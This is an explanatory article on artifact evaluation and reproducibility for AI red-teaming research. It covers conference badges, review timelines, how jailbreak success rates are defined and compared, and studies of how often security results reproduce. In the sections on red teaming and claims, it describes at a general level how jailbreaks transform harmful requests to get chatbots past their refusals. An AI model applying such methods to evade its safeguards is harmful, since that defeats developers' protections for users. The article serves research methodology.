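# Artifact Evaluation and Reproducibility in AI Red-Teaming Research

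## What artifact evaluation is and what a red-teaming paper claims

Artifact evaluation is a procedure in which an academic conference checks the code, data and other materials behind its papers, usually after accepting them. It began in database and software engineering research, and the main computer security conferences have since adopted it. Security researchers also study attacks on AI models. They may report, for instance, that a technique gets a chatbot to answer 80% of the dangerous requests it should refuse, or that a new safeguard stops the technique. Often, only the people who reported such a result have checked it. *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues, 2025) points out that peer reviewers ask whether the conclusions follow from the data but traditionally do not ask whether the data are real. D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues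 chaired the artifact committees of EuroSys, a large conference on computer systems.

### Artifacts and badges

An artifact is a digital object that researchers made for a study or generated by carrying it out. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, takes that definition from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much of computer science research. USENIX, the association behind the USENIX Security Symposium, counts software, hardware, raw survey results, machine-checked proofs, models and test suites as artifacts. In research on attacking AI models, the artifact is mostly code, data, prompts, model outputs and the instructions for using them. An artifact evaluation committee of volunteers, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, checks the artifact.

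The committee awards badges, which appear on the paper's first page. Security and systems conferences commonly use three, which mean quite different things.

The Available badge means that the authors have put the artifact in a permanent public archive. A GitHub page does not qualify at USENIX Security, because the authors could take it down. Reviewers confirm that they can retrieve the files and that the files relate to the paper. They don't have to run anything, and a warning about this appears on secartifacts, a website that publishes security conferences' artifact review results.

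Someone has to run the code before an artifact can earn the Functional badge. ACM requires the artifact to be documented, consistent, complete and exercisable, and sysartifacts' *Badges* page reproduces this wording for systems conferences. This means that the instructions are adequate, the materials match the paper and cover its core contributions, and the software runs.

The Reproduced badge means that people other than the authors obtained the paper's main results, using at least some of the authors' materials. The numbers don't have to be identical. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) asks for results within an allowed tolerance that still support the main claims, and it accepts a scaled-down version of a very long experiment if the authors can justify one. The width of the tolerance is a matter of judgment. D'Elia and colleagues note that even two runs on the same machine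 differ slightly, since room temperature affects processor speed. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2,009 security papers, used a tolerance of 10% of the published figure. For an attack reported at 64%, that would allow anything from about 58% to 70%.

The badges are independent, so a paper can have any combination of them, and a reader told only that it "passed artifact evaluation" doesn't know which. At the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), the committee evaluated 114 artifacts and, according to secartifacts' *Results* page, gave 112 the Available badge, 97 the Functional badge and 70 the Reproduced badge.

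### Reproduction and replication

Here, "reproduce" and "replicate" have the meanings given in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Reproducing a result means obtaining consistent results from the original data, code and conditions of analysis. Replicating it means obtaining consistent results in a separate study of the same question, with newly gathered data. In computing, replication also covers a test with newly written code or a different method.

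Suppose a team reports a successful attack on a chatbot. A second team reproduces the result by running the first team's program and requests against the same model. The second team replicates the result by writing its own version of the attack, or new requests, and finding that the attack still works. A result can be reproducible without being replicable. For example, if the original scoring program counts harmless answers as successes, a rerun will count them too.

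In 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of "replicated" and "reproduced" on the advice of the National Information Standards Organization, to bring computing into line with other sciences (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A "Results Replicated" badge from before May 15, 2020 therefore means that an independent group got the result with the authors' own artifact, which ACM now calls "Results Reproduced". ACM prints a version number on newer badges to distinguish the two. The old vocabulary still appears in ACM WiSec's *Call for Artifacts* for 2026, which invites authors to have their work certified as "replicable" and then describes the badge as one for reproducibility.

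### How the practice reached security conferences

SIGMOD, a leading database conference, made the first large attempt in 2008 under its *Experimental Repeatability Requirements*. Despite the name, participation was voluntary and did not affect whether a paper was accepted. Manolescu, Afanasiev and colleagues report in *The Repeatability Experiment of SIGMOD 2008* that researchers took part with 288 of the 436 submitted papers. Among those who could not comply, one team said it had lost old code, and another said it had tested its method on randomly chosen documents without recording which ones.

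The name "artifact evaluation" and the badge date from ESEC/FSE 2011, a software engineering conference. In *Artifact Evaluation for Software Conferences*, Krishnamurthi describes how he and his fellow organizers invited artifact submissions for all 34 accepted papers, to be evaluated by a committee of 12. They received 14, of which seven met or exceeded expectations. Some failures were trivial (one student had sent the wrong version), but the committee had disbanded by the time the corrected files arrived. The idea nearly lapsed because neither successor conference in 2012 repeated the exercise in that form, but ECOOP, another software conference, took it up for 2013.

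Security researchers took up artifact evaluation in 2017 at two specialized venues, WiSec, which covers wireless and mobile security, and the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC). ACSAC's *Artifacts* page for that year calls the evaluation a "new initiative" and lists 12 artifacts. USENIX Security was the first large security conference to set up an evaluation committee, for its 2020 edition, and it allowed about two weeks for each round of checking. The ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) followed in 2023, and its *Call For Artifacts* (2023) described the evaluation as the venue's first. NDSS began in 2024. IEEE S&P came last, with its 2026 edition, as a member of its committee noted in *Serving on the AECs at IEEE S&P'26 and NSDI'26* (2025). That year the committee gave 56 artifacts the Available badge and 37 the Reproduced badge, according to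 secartifacts.

USENIX Security evaluated 37 artifacts in 2020, 142 in 2024 and 394 in 2025, according to *Security Conferences*, a page of running statistics. Much of the last increase came from a rule change. By 2025 USENIX was checking availability as a condition of acceptance, while the Functional and Reproduced badges stayed optional. All 394 artifacts earned the Available badge, and 150 earned the Reproduced badge.

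### Red teaming and jailbreaks

Red teaming is the deliberate probing of a system for harmful or unsafe behavior. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for people who played the Soviet Union against an American "blue team". People in computer security borrowed the term for exercises that model an adversary. A 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system.

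That definition leaves much unspecified, so practice varies. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises on well-known AI systems and found that they differed in their aims, their testers, the testers' access to the model and what the organizers published afterwards. The public could see specific examples of the harmful behavior testers had found in only three of the six, one of which released its full set of 38,961 attacks. No standard governed what an organization had to disclose, so outsiders could seldom judge how much weight to give a clean result.

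Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as help with fraud or weapons, and may add filters that block what the training misses. A jailbreak, one product of red teaming, is an input or procedure that gets the model to answer anyway. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the usual form in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The attacker starts with a plain harmful request, then either transforms it, for example by adding text, or leaves it alone and changes the settings under which the model runs. The model responds, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, a trained classifier or another language model. Attackers may develop the attack on the target model itself, or develop it on a different model and then use it on the target, which researchers call a transfer attack.

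### What a red-teaming artifact contains

Each step leaves something behind that an outsider would need in order to check the result.

| Part | What it holds | What an outsider cannot settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | The list of things the model should refuse | Whether answering them would really do harm |
| Attack code | The program that transforms the requests, with its parameters | Whether the published method produces the attack |
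| Generated prompts | The exact text that went to the model | Whether those particular prompts work |
| Target model and settings | Model version, standing instructions, randomness, length limits, filters | Whether a rerun tests the same system |
| Saved responses | Every answer, failures included | Whether a different judge would agree |
| Judge | The rule, classifier, model or human guidelines | What counted as a success |
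| Scores | A verdict for each response, and the calculation of the total | How the published percentage came about |

*JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks and defenses, already keeps most of this material in a public archive to give later researchers a stable basis of comparison. Each entry contains the prompts, the responses and the verdicts on them, along with the attack's parameters, its success rate and the number of queries it sent to the model, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). The same work acknowledges that researchers have hesitated to release such material because others might misuse it.

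Chouldechova and colleagues found that authors frequently defined their success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the code they released. Without saved model responses, nobody can later recompute a success rate under another definition. Chouldechova's team had to run new experiments for its own case study because existing logs were not detailed enough.

The list of requests deserves the same suspicion. The team examined ten requests labeled in one published set as breaches of OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering would have clearly violated the rules for one request, was borderline for seven, and was plainly allowed for two. A judge who looks only for compliance would score answers to those last two as successful attacks, even though the model did nothing wrong by answering.

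### The attack success rate

Most red-teaming papers report their main result as an attack success rate, the share of tested requests on which the judge scores the attack as a success. An attack that succeeds on 32 of 50 requests has a rate of 64%.

Chouldechova and colleagues observe that the name is slightly misleading because the rate usually counts requests, not individual attacks. If the attacker tries ten versions of each of those 50 requests, and 60 of the 500 attempts succeed across 32 requests, the rate is still 64% by request but only 12% by attempt. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which one a paper reports to interpret it. The response budget (how many responses an attack may draw for each request before scoring) and the judge can each change the rate substantially.

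### Three kinds of claim

Researchers use such experiments to support claims of quite different strength, and evidence that would settle one claim may be nearly useless for another.

The most modest claim is that an attack can succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". It requires one prompt, one saved response, the exact model and settings, and a good reason to regard the response as harmful, but no success rate. An evaluator can read the response and then send the prompt again. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so one failed rerun does not refute the claim. An attack that works one time in ten will fail on a single retry 90% of the time, but 20 independent retries have about an 88% chance of producing at least one success. This sort of claim suits artifact evaluation well, provided the committee can still access the model.

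A claim about an attack's general success rate needs more evidence than a report of its results on a particular set of requests. The saved responses and the judge are enough to check the claim that "the attack succeeded on 32 of these 50 requests." But "the attack succeeds 64% of the time" is an inference about requests that nobody tested. Even if the 50 were a random sample of the requests that matter, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 76%. Researchers rarely have a random sample, since they tend to write the requests themselves or borrow someone else's list.

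Comparisons are harder still. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a new jailbreak that scores 65% and an older one that scores 40%. These scores show that the new method is better only if two conditions hold. First, the rates must measure the same quantity. They don't if one method kept its best response out of many and the other got a single try, which the team likens to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one. Second, the measurements must be accurate, which fails if the judge makes more mistakes on one method's outputs than on the other's. A committee can rerun both experiments, get the same scores, and award the Reproduced badge without checking either condition. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) documents that benchmarks also differ in what they count as harmful, how they build attacks, which systems they test and how they score,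 so readers cannot safely compare figures from different benchmarks.

The third claim is that a defense holds. An evaluator can reproduce the measured part of this claim, such as a drop in the attacks' success rate from 64% of requests to 2% with the safeguard in place. But people who deploy a defense want to know how it will fare against future attackers, and they cannot learn that by rerunning old attacks. An author in the 2008 SIGMOD trial had already raised the general problem with reruns. He told the organizers that his experiments were fully deterministic and that "if it is wrong, running again my own program would not detect it." They replied that they had never set out to declare experiments right or wrong, only to establish that the code gave similar results when someone else ran it.

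Useful evidence about a defense has to come from fresh attempts to break it, above all from adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the specific safeguard. Scores on a public list of attack prompts can mislead, because a developer can train a model against the list and raise its scores without making the model any harder to break. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* raises this risk about openly released test sets. One reliable success disproves a claim that the defense stops every attack, while repeated failures support that claim only to the extent that the attackers were skilled, well informed and given enough time.

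## How a conference runs artifact review

USENIX Security 2026 is a useful example because its organizers checked artifacts at several stages and could withdraw a paper's acceptance over them. Other security and systems conferences use much of the same procedure, with milder consequences. The large machine-learning conferences, where many jailbreak papers appear, use different methods.

### One paper's path through USENIX Security

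Suppose a team submits a paper on a new jailbreak it has built to the first of the conference's two 2026 cycles. USENIX published the submission and review dates in its call for papers, and the dates for the later artifact checks in its call for artifacts.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | Authors submit the paper and its artifacts |
| October 7, 2025 | Authors of papers rejected early receive the news |
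| November 6–13, 2025 | Remaining authors respond to the reviews |
| December 4, 2025 | Authors learn whether USENIX has conditionally accepted the paper |
| December 11, 2025 | Authors submit public artifacts for the availability check |
| January 13, 2026 | Committee announces the availability decisions |
| January 15, 2026 | Authors submit the final paper |
| January 29, 2026 | Authors who want further badges submit their artifacts again |
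| February 6 to March 4, 2026 | Evaluators and authors discuss problems |
| March 11, 2026 | Committee announces the Functional and Reproduced badges |

The team must share its artifacts when it submits the paper. An "Open Science" appendix of up to one page lists everything reviewers need to evaluate the paper's contribution and explains how to get it. The links are anonymous because reviewers must not know who wrote the paper. Reviewers can consult the code and data while they judge the paper. If the team wants to withhold anything, it must give its reasons then. Reviewers who find the reasons unconvincing can insist on seeing the artifact, and USENIX rejects the paper if the team still refuses.

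In December the team learns that USENIX has accepted the paper, on condition that the artifacts pass an availability check. The team has a week to upload them to a permanent archive such as Zenodo, and it submits the new link with the old anonymous one. The artifact evaluation committee checks that the team has published everything it promised, that the public files correspond to the ones it submitted with the paper, and that they cover the main contributions. Comparing the two versions prevents a team from showing reviewers a complete package and then publishing only part of it.

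Under USENIX's *Submission instructions*, a paper loses its acceptance if its artifacts fail this check or its authors miss the deadline. USENIX also rescinds acceptance if the authors later restrict access to non-sensitive material.

Up to this point, nobody has to run the code. Authors who want it run apply for the Functional badge, the Reproduced badge or both, two weeks after the final paper is due. At least two committee members review each artifact. They know who the authors are but stay anonymous, and they can question the authors for about four weeks. Much of this exchange is about fixing the artifact. For example, an evaluator reports that a script crashes, the authors fix it, and the evaluator tries again. The authors can first provide a GitHub repository or a login to their own machine, but they must put the final version in a permanent archive to receive a badge.

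The committee decides on these two badges eight weeks after the final paper is due, so the official paper can show only the Available badge. The authors put the others on a separate appendix, which USENIX publishes on secartifacts. Readers who see only the paper's first page won't know whether anyone reran the experiments.

In the first 2026 cycle, 149 papers earned the Available badge, 51 the Functional badge and 44 the Reproduced badge, according to the badge statistics page *USENIX Security*. At least two of the 149 papers concern jailbreaks of AI models. *JailbreakScope* examines what happens inside a model during a jailbreak, and *Sirens Whisper* uses near-ultrasonic sound to attack models that take spoken input. secartifacts lists both with only the Available badge. The missing badges don't count against either paper, because the list does not distinguish authors who never applied for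 them from authors who applied and failed.

USENIX has kept the design for 2027 but now gives authors three extra days after the paper deadline to anonymize and upload their artifacts. Authors may not change the files after that.

### The appendix and the "kick the tires" phase

EuroSys has run an optional artifact review since 2021. Participating authors must write an artifact appendix for evaluators that lists the required hardware and software and the main claims the artifact supports. The appendix also matches each claim to an experiment and to the figure or table with the published result. USENIX requires a similar document for its two optional badges and recommends a maximum of three pages. In a jailbreak paper's appendix, one entry might state that the attack succeeds on 32 of 50 requests against a named model version, with one response per request. It would then name the script to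 run, estimate the running time and cite the published figure for comparison.

Evaluation opens with a phase called "kick the tires", in which evaluators check that a full review is possible. They confirm that they have suitable hardware, that any remote login works, and that the package contains the necessary instructions and components. If something is wrong, the chairs can reassign the artifact or ask the authors for what is missing. An evaluator of a jailbreak paper might find that the code needs a paid account with the model's provider, or that the provider has withdrawn the model. D'Elia and colleagues report that since 2022 EuroSys has set aside between 3 and 14 days for this phase, out of a review lasting between 18 and 47 days. The summer cycle of NDSS 2026 gave authors and evaluators about a week for it.

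EuroSys evaluators then write their reviews, which the authors see immediately and can act on before the deadline. They use a checklist for each badge because ACM's definitions leave much to interpretation. The Reproduced badge, for example, depends on a paper's "main results", and ACM does not specify how to identify them. In a survey after the 2022 edition, committee members said the checklists made their work easier.

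Mistakes can still happen after the evaluators have finished. D'Elia and colleagues saw several teams accidentally delete important scripts or data while tidying their files for the permanent archive. Careful evaluators caught this by comparing the final upload with the version they had tested.

### Who names the claims

The reviewers who accept a paper often disagree with the artifact evaluators or the authors about which of its claims matter. D'Elia and colleagues consider this a recurring problem at EuroSys. Paper reviewers form a clear view of what the artifact should support, but they don't write it down for the artifact committee, which works from the authors' proposed list of claims. On multiple occasions, evaluators asked authors why they had left out parts of the paper that looked important. The chairs could do little except mediate because they didn't know the papers well enough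 technically to settle the matter. In most cases, the committee awarded badges after checking only some of the experiments.

A jailbreak paper could earn the Reproduced badge without anyone checking its main claim. Suppose reviewers accepted the paper because its new attack outperformed three older ones, but its appendix lists only the new attack's success rate of 64%. The evaluators rerun that experiment, get 64% again and award the badge without checking the comparison with the older attacks.

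Authors could list the results for evaluators to check, since they know which experiments an outsider can finish in the time available and can warn about difficulties. But they also have an incentive to pick the results most likely to be reproduced. Paper reviewers have less of a stake in the outcome and know what persuaded them, but they are busy, and few will have tried to run the code.

D'Elia and colleagues propose several ways to connect the two committees. The simplest is an extra box on the review form, where paper reviewers name the results they expect the artifact to support. A more demanding version would publish those expectations with the paper, along with the evaluators' remarks on whether the artifact met them. In another proposal, authors would state in the submission which claims others can reproduce, and reviewers who accepted the paper would also be approving that list.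 If the artifact later failed to support those claims, the same reviewers would decide whether the paper should still appear.

This last arrangement looks like the best fit for attack papers, because it adds little work for reviewers and stops authors from deciding the list of claims alone. USENIX already does part of this, since reviewers see the Open Science appendix before they decide on a paper, and the artifact committee later makes sure the authors provide what it lists. But the appendix lists files, and the authors still choose the claims for the Reproduced badge afterwards.

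### The organizer's other choices

A conference can make artifact review optional or mandatory. Optional review lets evaluators focus on authors who have prepared for it, but it misses many papers. An average of 58% of accepted EuroSys papers took part each year, and authors with the messiest code have the least reason to volunteer. Mandatory review includes those authors too, and they know from the start that they will have to produce a usable package.

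Requiring papers to share their artifacts also changes what the badge statistics mean. At USENIX Security, the share of artifacts with the Reproduced badge fell from 70% in 2024 to 38% in 2025, when sharing became mandatory, and to 30% in the first cycle of 2026. The later totals include every paper that shared its files, and many authors may never have sought the badge, so the decline does not necessarily mean that artifacts got worse. The number of Reproduced badges rose from 99 in 2024 to 150 in 2025.

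The main objection to requiring artifacts is that some good research is difficult to share. Companies that describe their own large systems face privacy and business constraints, and some researchers fear that badges will discourage work that doesn't suit artifact review. D'Elia and colleagues would require artifacts to be available and eventually functional, with exemptions for industry papers, but they consider compulsory reproduction unrealistic. Their caution seems right for red teaming, where an attack on a commercial chatbot may fail when rerun only because the provider has changed the model.

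**Before or after acceptance.** If a conference reviews artifacts before it accepts papers, organizers have the most leverage and reviewers can use the artifact to judge the paper. But authors must then package code even for papers that the conference will reject. Reviewing artifacts after acceptance avoids this but leaves less time. In the NDSS summer cycle, authors submitted artifacts on July 14, 2025, the committee announced its decisions on September 8, and final papers were due two days later. At USENIX, authors share artifacts before acceptance and reviewers run the code afterwards. D'Elia and colleagues suggest that other venues could ask authors to start preparing artifacts once their papers survive the early-rejection round.

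Some communities go further. Conferences on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software is correct, require papers presenting a new tool to pass artifact evaluation. A workshop on fuzzing, a way of finding software bugs with automatically generated inputs, has used registered reports. In that format, authors submit their methods before they have results, and the venue commits to publishing whatever they find if they follow the plan. A red-teaming group using this format would have to choose its requests, judge and response budget before running the attack, so it couldn't later pick the combination that made the attack look strongest.

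A conference can check only whether artifacts are available, or it can check the results too. Checking availability is quick and lets others do the slower checks later. Mobile systems conferences concentrate on availability and generally discourage authors from seeking reproducibility badges during the review. However, artifacts can disappear even from archives meant to be permanent. D'Elia and colleagues found that Zenodo had removed one EuroSys artifact at the uploader's request, and they want conferences to control such removals.

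The Functional badge means less than its name suggests, because many venues, including EuroSys, require only a minimal working example. A jailbreak artifact might pass by attacking one model with one request. To test a published success rate, evaluators have to run the experiment. An organizer with few evaluators can reasonably require all authors to make their artifacts available and rerun experiments only for those who ask, as USENIX does.

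### A jailbreak study that earned all three badges

At least one large jailbreak study has gone through the whole procedure. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 13 attacks and five defenses. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of paper that analyzes and organizes existing research and sometimes adds new experiments. Xu, Hu and colleagues argue that attack success rates alone give too narrow a picture, and they built Security Cube, a testing framework that uses several measures. Their artifact, a 481.5-megabyte archive of code, benchmarks and other materials, entered review in the first cycle of IEEE S&P 2026.

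Participation in artifact evaluation at IEEE S&P was optional. The conference's *Artifact Evaluation Process* asked authors to state their key claims, choose their badges and package the code to run on a public research computing service, with exceptions for special hardware. Each artifact had at least two evaluators, who followed the authors' instructions after a kick-the-tires period. Each experiment was supposed to take no more than a day, scaled down if necessary.

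Both IEEE S&P's *Accepted Artifacts* and secartifacts list the study with the Available, Functional and Reproduced badges. Evaluators outside the team therefore obtained results that supported the paper's stated main claims, which is more than most jailbreak papers can show. It is harder to tell how much of the benchmark they reran, because neither list includes the experiments they ran. Thirteen attacks against five defenses make 65 pairings for every model tested, so a full rerun could easily exceed a day. Publishing the list of checked claims next to the badges would fix this with almost no effort.

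*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models*, another attack paper from the same edition, has only the Available badge. IEEE S&P has kept artifact review optional for 2027 and warns authors that its evaluation period is shorter than at other conferences.

### What machine-learning conferences do instead

D'Elia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that machine-learning venues had no artifact evaluation but encouraged reproducibility in other ways. The three largest machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

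NeurIPS (2026) relies on a checklist that every author in the main track must complete. It covers reproducibility, transparency, ethics and the effects of the work on society. The conference tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection. It encourages authors to upload code but does not require it, and reviewers don't have to read supplementary material or run any code. The checklist may prompt authors to report a missing detail, but nobody is assigned to check whether the answers are true.

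NeurIPS has a stricter rule in its Evaluations and Datasets track than in its main track. Authors must release code at submission if their main contribution is a reusable program, such as a benchmark suite. This would apply to a new jailbreak benchmark, but authors could submit a new jailbreak to the main track without code.

| Venue | Sharing artifacts | Who runs the code | Effect on acceptance |
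|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Required at submission, with exceptions | Artifact committee, if authors ask | USENIX can withdraw acceptance if shareable artifacts are not public |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Encouraged after acceptance | Artifact committee, if authors ask | None; authors earn badges |
| NDSS 2026 | Optional after acceptance | Artifact committee, if authors ask | None; authors earn badges |
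| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Encouraged | Reviewers, if they choose | A "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection |

Machine-learning researchers have put more of their effort into checking papers after publication. Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR in 2018, inviting researchers to pick a published paper, try to reproduce it and report the results. The challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a study must first pass peer review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The track's organizers then briefly check that it fits the track. Authors present their work at the conference in Sydney on December 6–13, 2026, but NeurIPS does not include the papers in its proceedings.

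Unlike an artifact evaluator, a reproduction team chooses its own target, can take months, and may test the claim on new data or models. The team also gets a publication, whereas an evaluator helps someone else's paper earn a badge. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* states that a paper is never simply reproducible or not, and that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation. The drawback of letting teams choose their targets is that a paper nobody picks goes unchecked.

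In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) call for conferences to go beyond reproduction and set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They argue that machine-learning conferences have no good way to correct a flawed paper after publication. Unlike journals, the conferences have no editorial board that can retract a paper or attach a correction, and they leave withdrawal to the authors. ICLR allows public comments on submissions, but the team believes few readers see them and they carry little weight. Critics therefore turn to blogs and social media, where no independent expert assesses the criticism and authors can wait for attention to fade. The team doubts that better reviewing before publication would solve this, because NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025 and reviewers had only a few weeks to assess them.

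Schaeffer and colleagues avoided the word "reproducibility" in the name because some results reproduce but still mislead, since they rest on an unrealistic assumption or a weak comparison. One of their examples is a paper that won an award at ICML in 2022. It presented training models on condensed data as a way to protect privacy. Critics replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative, and that its proof relied on a faulty assumption, which rerunning the code would not have exposed.

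The proposal recommends a trial run and would let the criticized authors take part in the review to keep it fair. Its evidence is mostly anecdotal, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the accounts may be one-sided. A critique also arrives after other researchers have begun to rely on the original paper. Still, a separate track would give critics time for work that paper reviewers and artifact evaluators can't fit into a few weeks.

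The new NeurIPS track accepts failed reproductions and tests of whether a claim generalizes, but only for claims from leading machine-learning conferences and journals. A failed reproduction of a jailbreak paper from a security conference may therefore not qualify. USENIX Security could have accepted such a study in 2026, when it invited papers that verify, refute or refine earlier results, but it has dropped that category for 2027.

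## How often published results reproduce, and whether review raises the rate

Badge totals cover only papers whose authors took part in artifact review. Measuring how often published results reproduce in general requires starting with every relevant paper a conference accepted, including those whose authors never shared any code. A group based at the University of Florida has done this twice for computer security and found that few papers come with code that outsiders can get working. The group also tried to measure whether review committees help, which was much harder.

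### From 744 papers to 59 matching results

For *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues collected 744 machine-learning papers published from 2013 to 2022 at the four leading security conferences (CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security). They included only papers whose authors had trained a model and reported a new performance figure for it.

The team then looked for code by following the links in the papers, searching for titles online and going through authors' websites. In one case, they found the link only in a Twitter thread. They tried to run all the code they found, which took about eight person-years of work and more than 10,000 hours of computing.

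| Stage | Papers | Share of the 744 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning papers examined | 744 | 100% |
| Code available | 298 | 40% |
| Code ran | 132 | 18% |
| Output matched the published result | 59 | 8% |

Missing code was the biggest obstacle, since 60% of the papers had none publicly available. Of the code that was available, 56% did not run. Outdated or unspecified software packages were the most common problem. Some repositories called files that their authors had never uploaded, and 13% had instructions that consisted only of a title. One contained more than 70 files with no explanation, and its main program did nothing because it was commented out.

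Code that ran often failed to settle anything. In 66 cases it lacked a file or setting, or it printed nothing that the team could compare with the paper. One paper claimed a performance gain, and its code printed only "DONE!". Another 11 artifacts gave a figure that differed from the published one. (These numbers come from adding up the outcomes for each conference. They total 302 artifacts instead of 298, so a few must be slightly off.)

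Only 70 artifacts produced a figure that Olszewski and colleagues could compare with the published one, and 59 of those (84%) matched, so the results do not show that 92% of the papers were wrong. But authors who share working code may also be more careful in general, so the 84% is weak evidence about the other 674 papers. The team also did not check whether the code did what it should.

The 8% figure is at best a rough guide for attacks on AI models. A paper that attacked an existing chatbot without training anything would not have qualified for the sample, which ends in 2022, before jailbreaking became a large research area.

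### How the test's own rules affect the figure

Olszewski and colleagues spent at most one hour setting up and debugging each artifact, trained models for at most 10 hours, and accepted results within 5% of the published figure.

The one-hour limit matters most. Of the available code, 28% worked straight away and 44% worked after up to an hour of repairs, and more time would presumably have raised the figure further. Artifact evaluators have weeks and can ask the authors to fix a crash, so an artifact could pass review and still fail this test. An earlier study of computer systems research by Collberg and Proebsting allowed only 30 minutes. Olszewski and colleagues report that code for 32% of those papers compiled within that time, but that nobody checked whether it produced the published results.

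The 10-hour limit applied when authors had shared the code for training a model but not the trained model. Only 17% of artifacts included a trained model, and some of the others needed months of training. A partly trained model usually performs worse than a finished one, so the limit could make a sound result appear not to reproduce.

The 5% tolerance means that a classifier with a published accuracy of 90% had to reach at least 85.5%. A wider tolerance would let few more results through, because only 11 artifacts ran and gave a different figure. If the tolerance or the training limit caused all 11 mismatches, the number of reproduced papers would rise from 59 to 70, or from 8% to 9% of the total. By comparison, 166 artifacts didn't run at all.

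The team also had a second person review every result and kept the more favorable outcome, which raised the figure. The age of the code lowered it, since the team was running code up to ten years old on current systems. Some of that code depended on the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and standard installers no longer provide that version. The 8% is therefore an estimate of how many papers still reproduce for an outsider within an hour. The share that would have reproduced at publication, with the authors' help, must be higher.

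A 2019 study by Edward Raff shows how much the rate depends on the test. Raff wrote his own code from the descriptions in 255 machine-learning papers published between 1984 and 2017, without using the authors' code, and obtained the published results for 62% of them. This was replication, so a missing file or an outdated package could not make a paper fail. The 62% can't be compared directly with the 8% because the papers were also different, but it is a good reason not to treat broken code as evidence of a false result.

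### The 2025 follow-up

Olszewski and colleagues then repeated the exercise on 2,009 papers from four smaller conferences, this time covering all areas of security from 2013 to 2023. Two of these, ACSAC and WiSec, had run artifact committees since 2017. The other two, the Asia Conference on Computer and Communications Security (AsiaCCS) and the European Symposium on Security and Privacy (Euro S&P), had none and served as the comparison.

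The team found artifacts for 579 papers, or 29%. About 35% of the artifacts it tested ran. Seventy-eight papers, or 3.9% of the total, had an artifact that ran and was designed to reproduce the paper's results.

This is about half the earlier rate, but the two figures measure different things. Many security artifacts are tools, such as a scanner or a new protocol, with no script that repeats the paper's experiments, so they could not count toward the 3.9% even if they worked well. Machine-learning papers have an advantage because running the model usually prints the figure the paper reports. The follow-up also allowed a difference of 10% instead of 5% (both studies cite Raff as the precedent for their tolerance), and it gave full credit to artifacts that reproduced only some of a paper's results. It doesn't report separately how many of the 78 came within the 10%. The machine-learning papers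 in the new sample did about as well as those in the old one: 36% had artifacts, and 39% of those ran.

The average over 11 years also hides a large improvement. In 2013, 3.3% of the papers had code and 0.8% had code that ran. By 2023, the figures were 50.2% and 21.0%. Some of the increase in code that ran may reflect age, since newer code has had less time to break, but age can't explain why so many more authors shared code.

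The conferences with committees did not consistently do better. The study's artifact counts for each conference differ between passages, so the table below uses its breakdown by outcome, which covers 489 artifacts.

| Conference | Artifact committee | Papers | Artifacts tested | Ran | Needed unavailable hardware or licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSAC | Since 2017 | 628 | 216 | 93 (43%) | 22 |
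| WiSec | Since 2017 | 302 | 64 | 14 (22%) | 18 |
| Euro S&P | None | 290 | 82 | 30 (37%) | 9 |
| AsiaCCS | None | 789 | 127 | 40 (31%) | 13 |

ACSAC had the highest rate and WiSec the lowest. WiSec's wireless artifacts often need radios or phones that the team didn't have. Excluding those artifacts raises its rate to 30%, still the lowest of the four when the others are adjusted the same way. The rows for ACSAC and WiSec also include four years before either had a committee, so they understate any improvement the committees made.

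### Does review make artifacts better?

In the best-known attempt to answer this, the 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues compared the share of papers with code before 2020 with the share from 2020 onward, because USENIX Security set up its committee that year. They used a permutation test, which shuffles the data between the two periods thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data show a bigger difference than the real data. This happened 6.8% of the time (p = 0.068), which is not statistically significant by the usual standards. They concluded that the committees had made no significant difference to availability.

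This test could hardly have detected an effect. It pooled all four conferences, although only USENIX Security had a committee during those years, so the other three would have diluted any improvement there. The test also seems to have used only ten data points, one per year. There are only 120 ways to pick three years out of ten, so a properly calculated p-value could not have been lower than about 0.008, which is above the paper's own significance threshold of 0.005.

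A significant result would not have proved much either, because authors were sharing more code every year, including at conferences without committees. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that trend would have looked like an effect of the committee.

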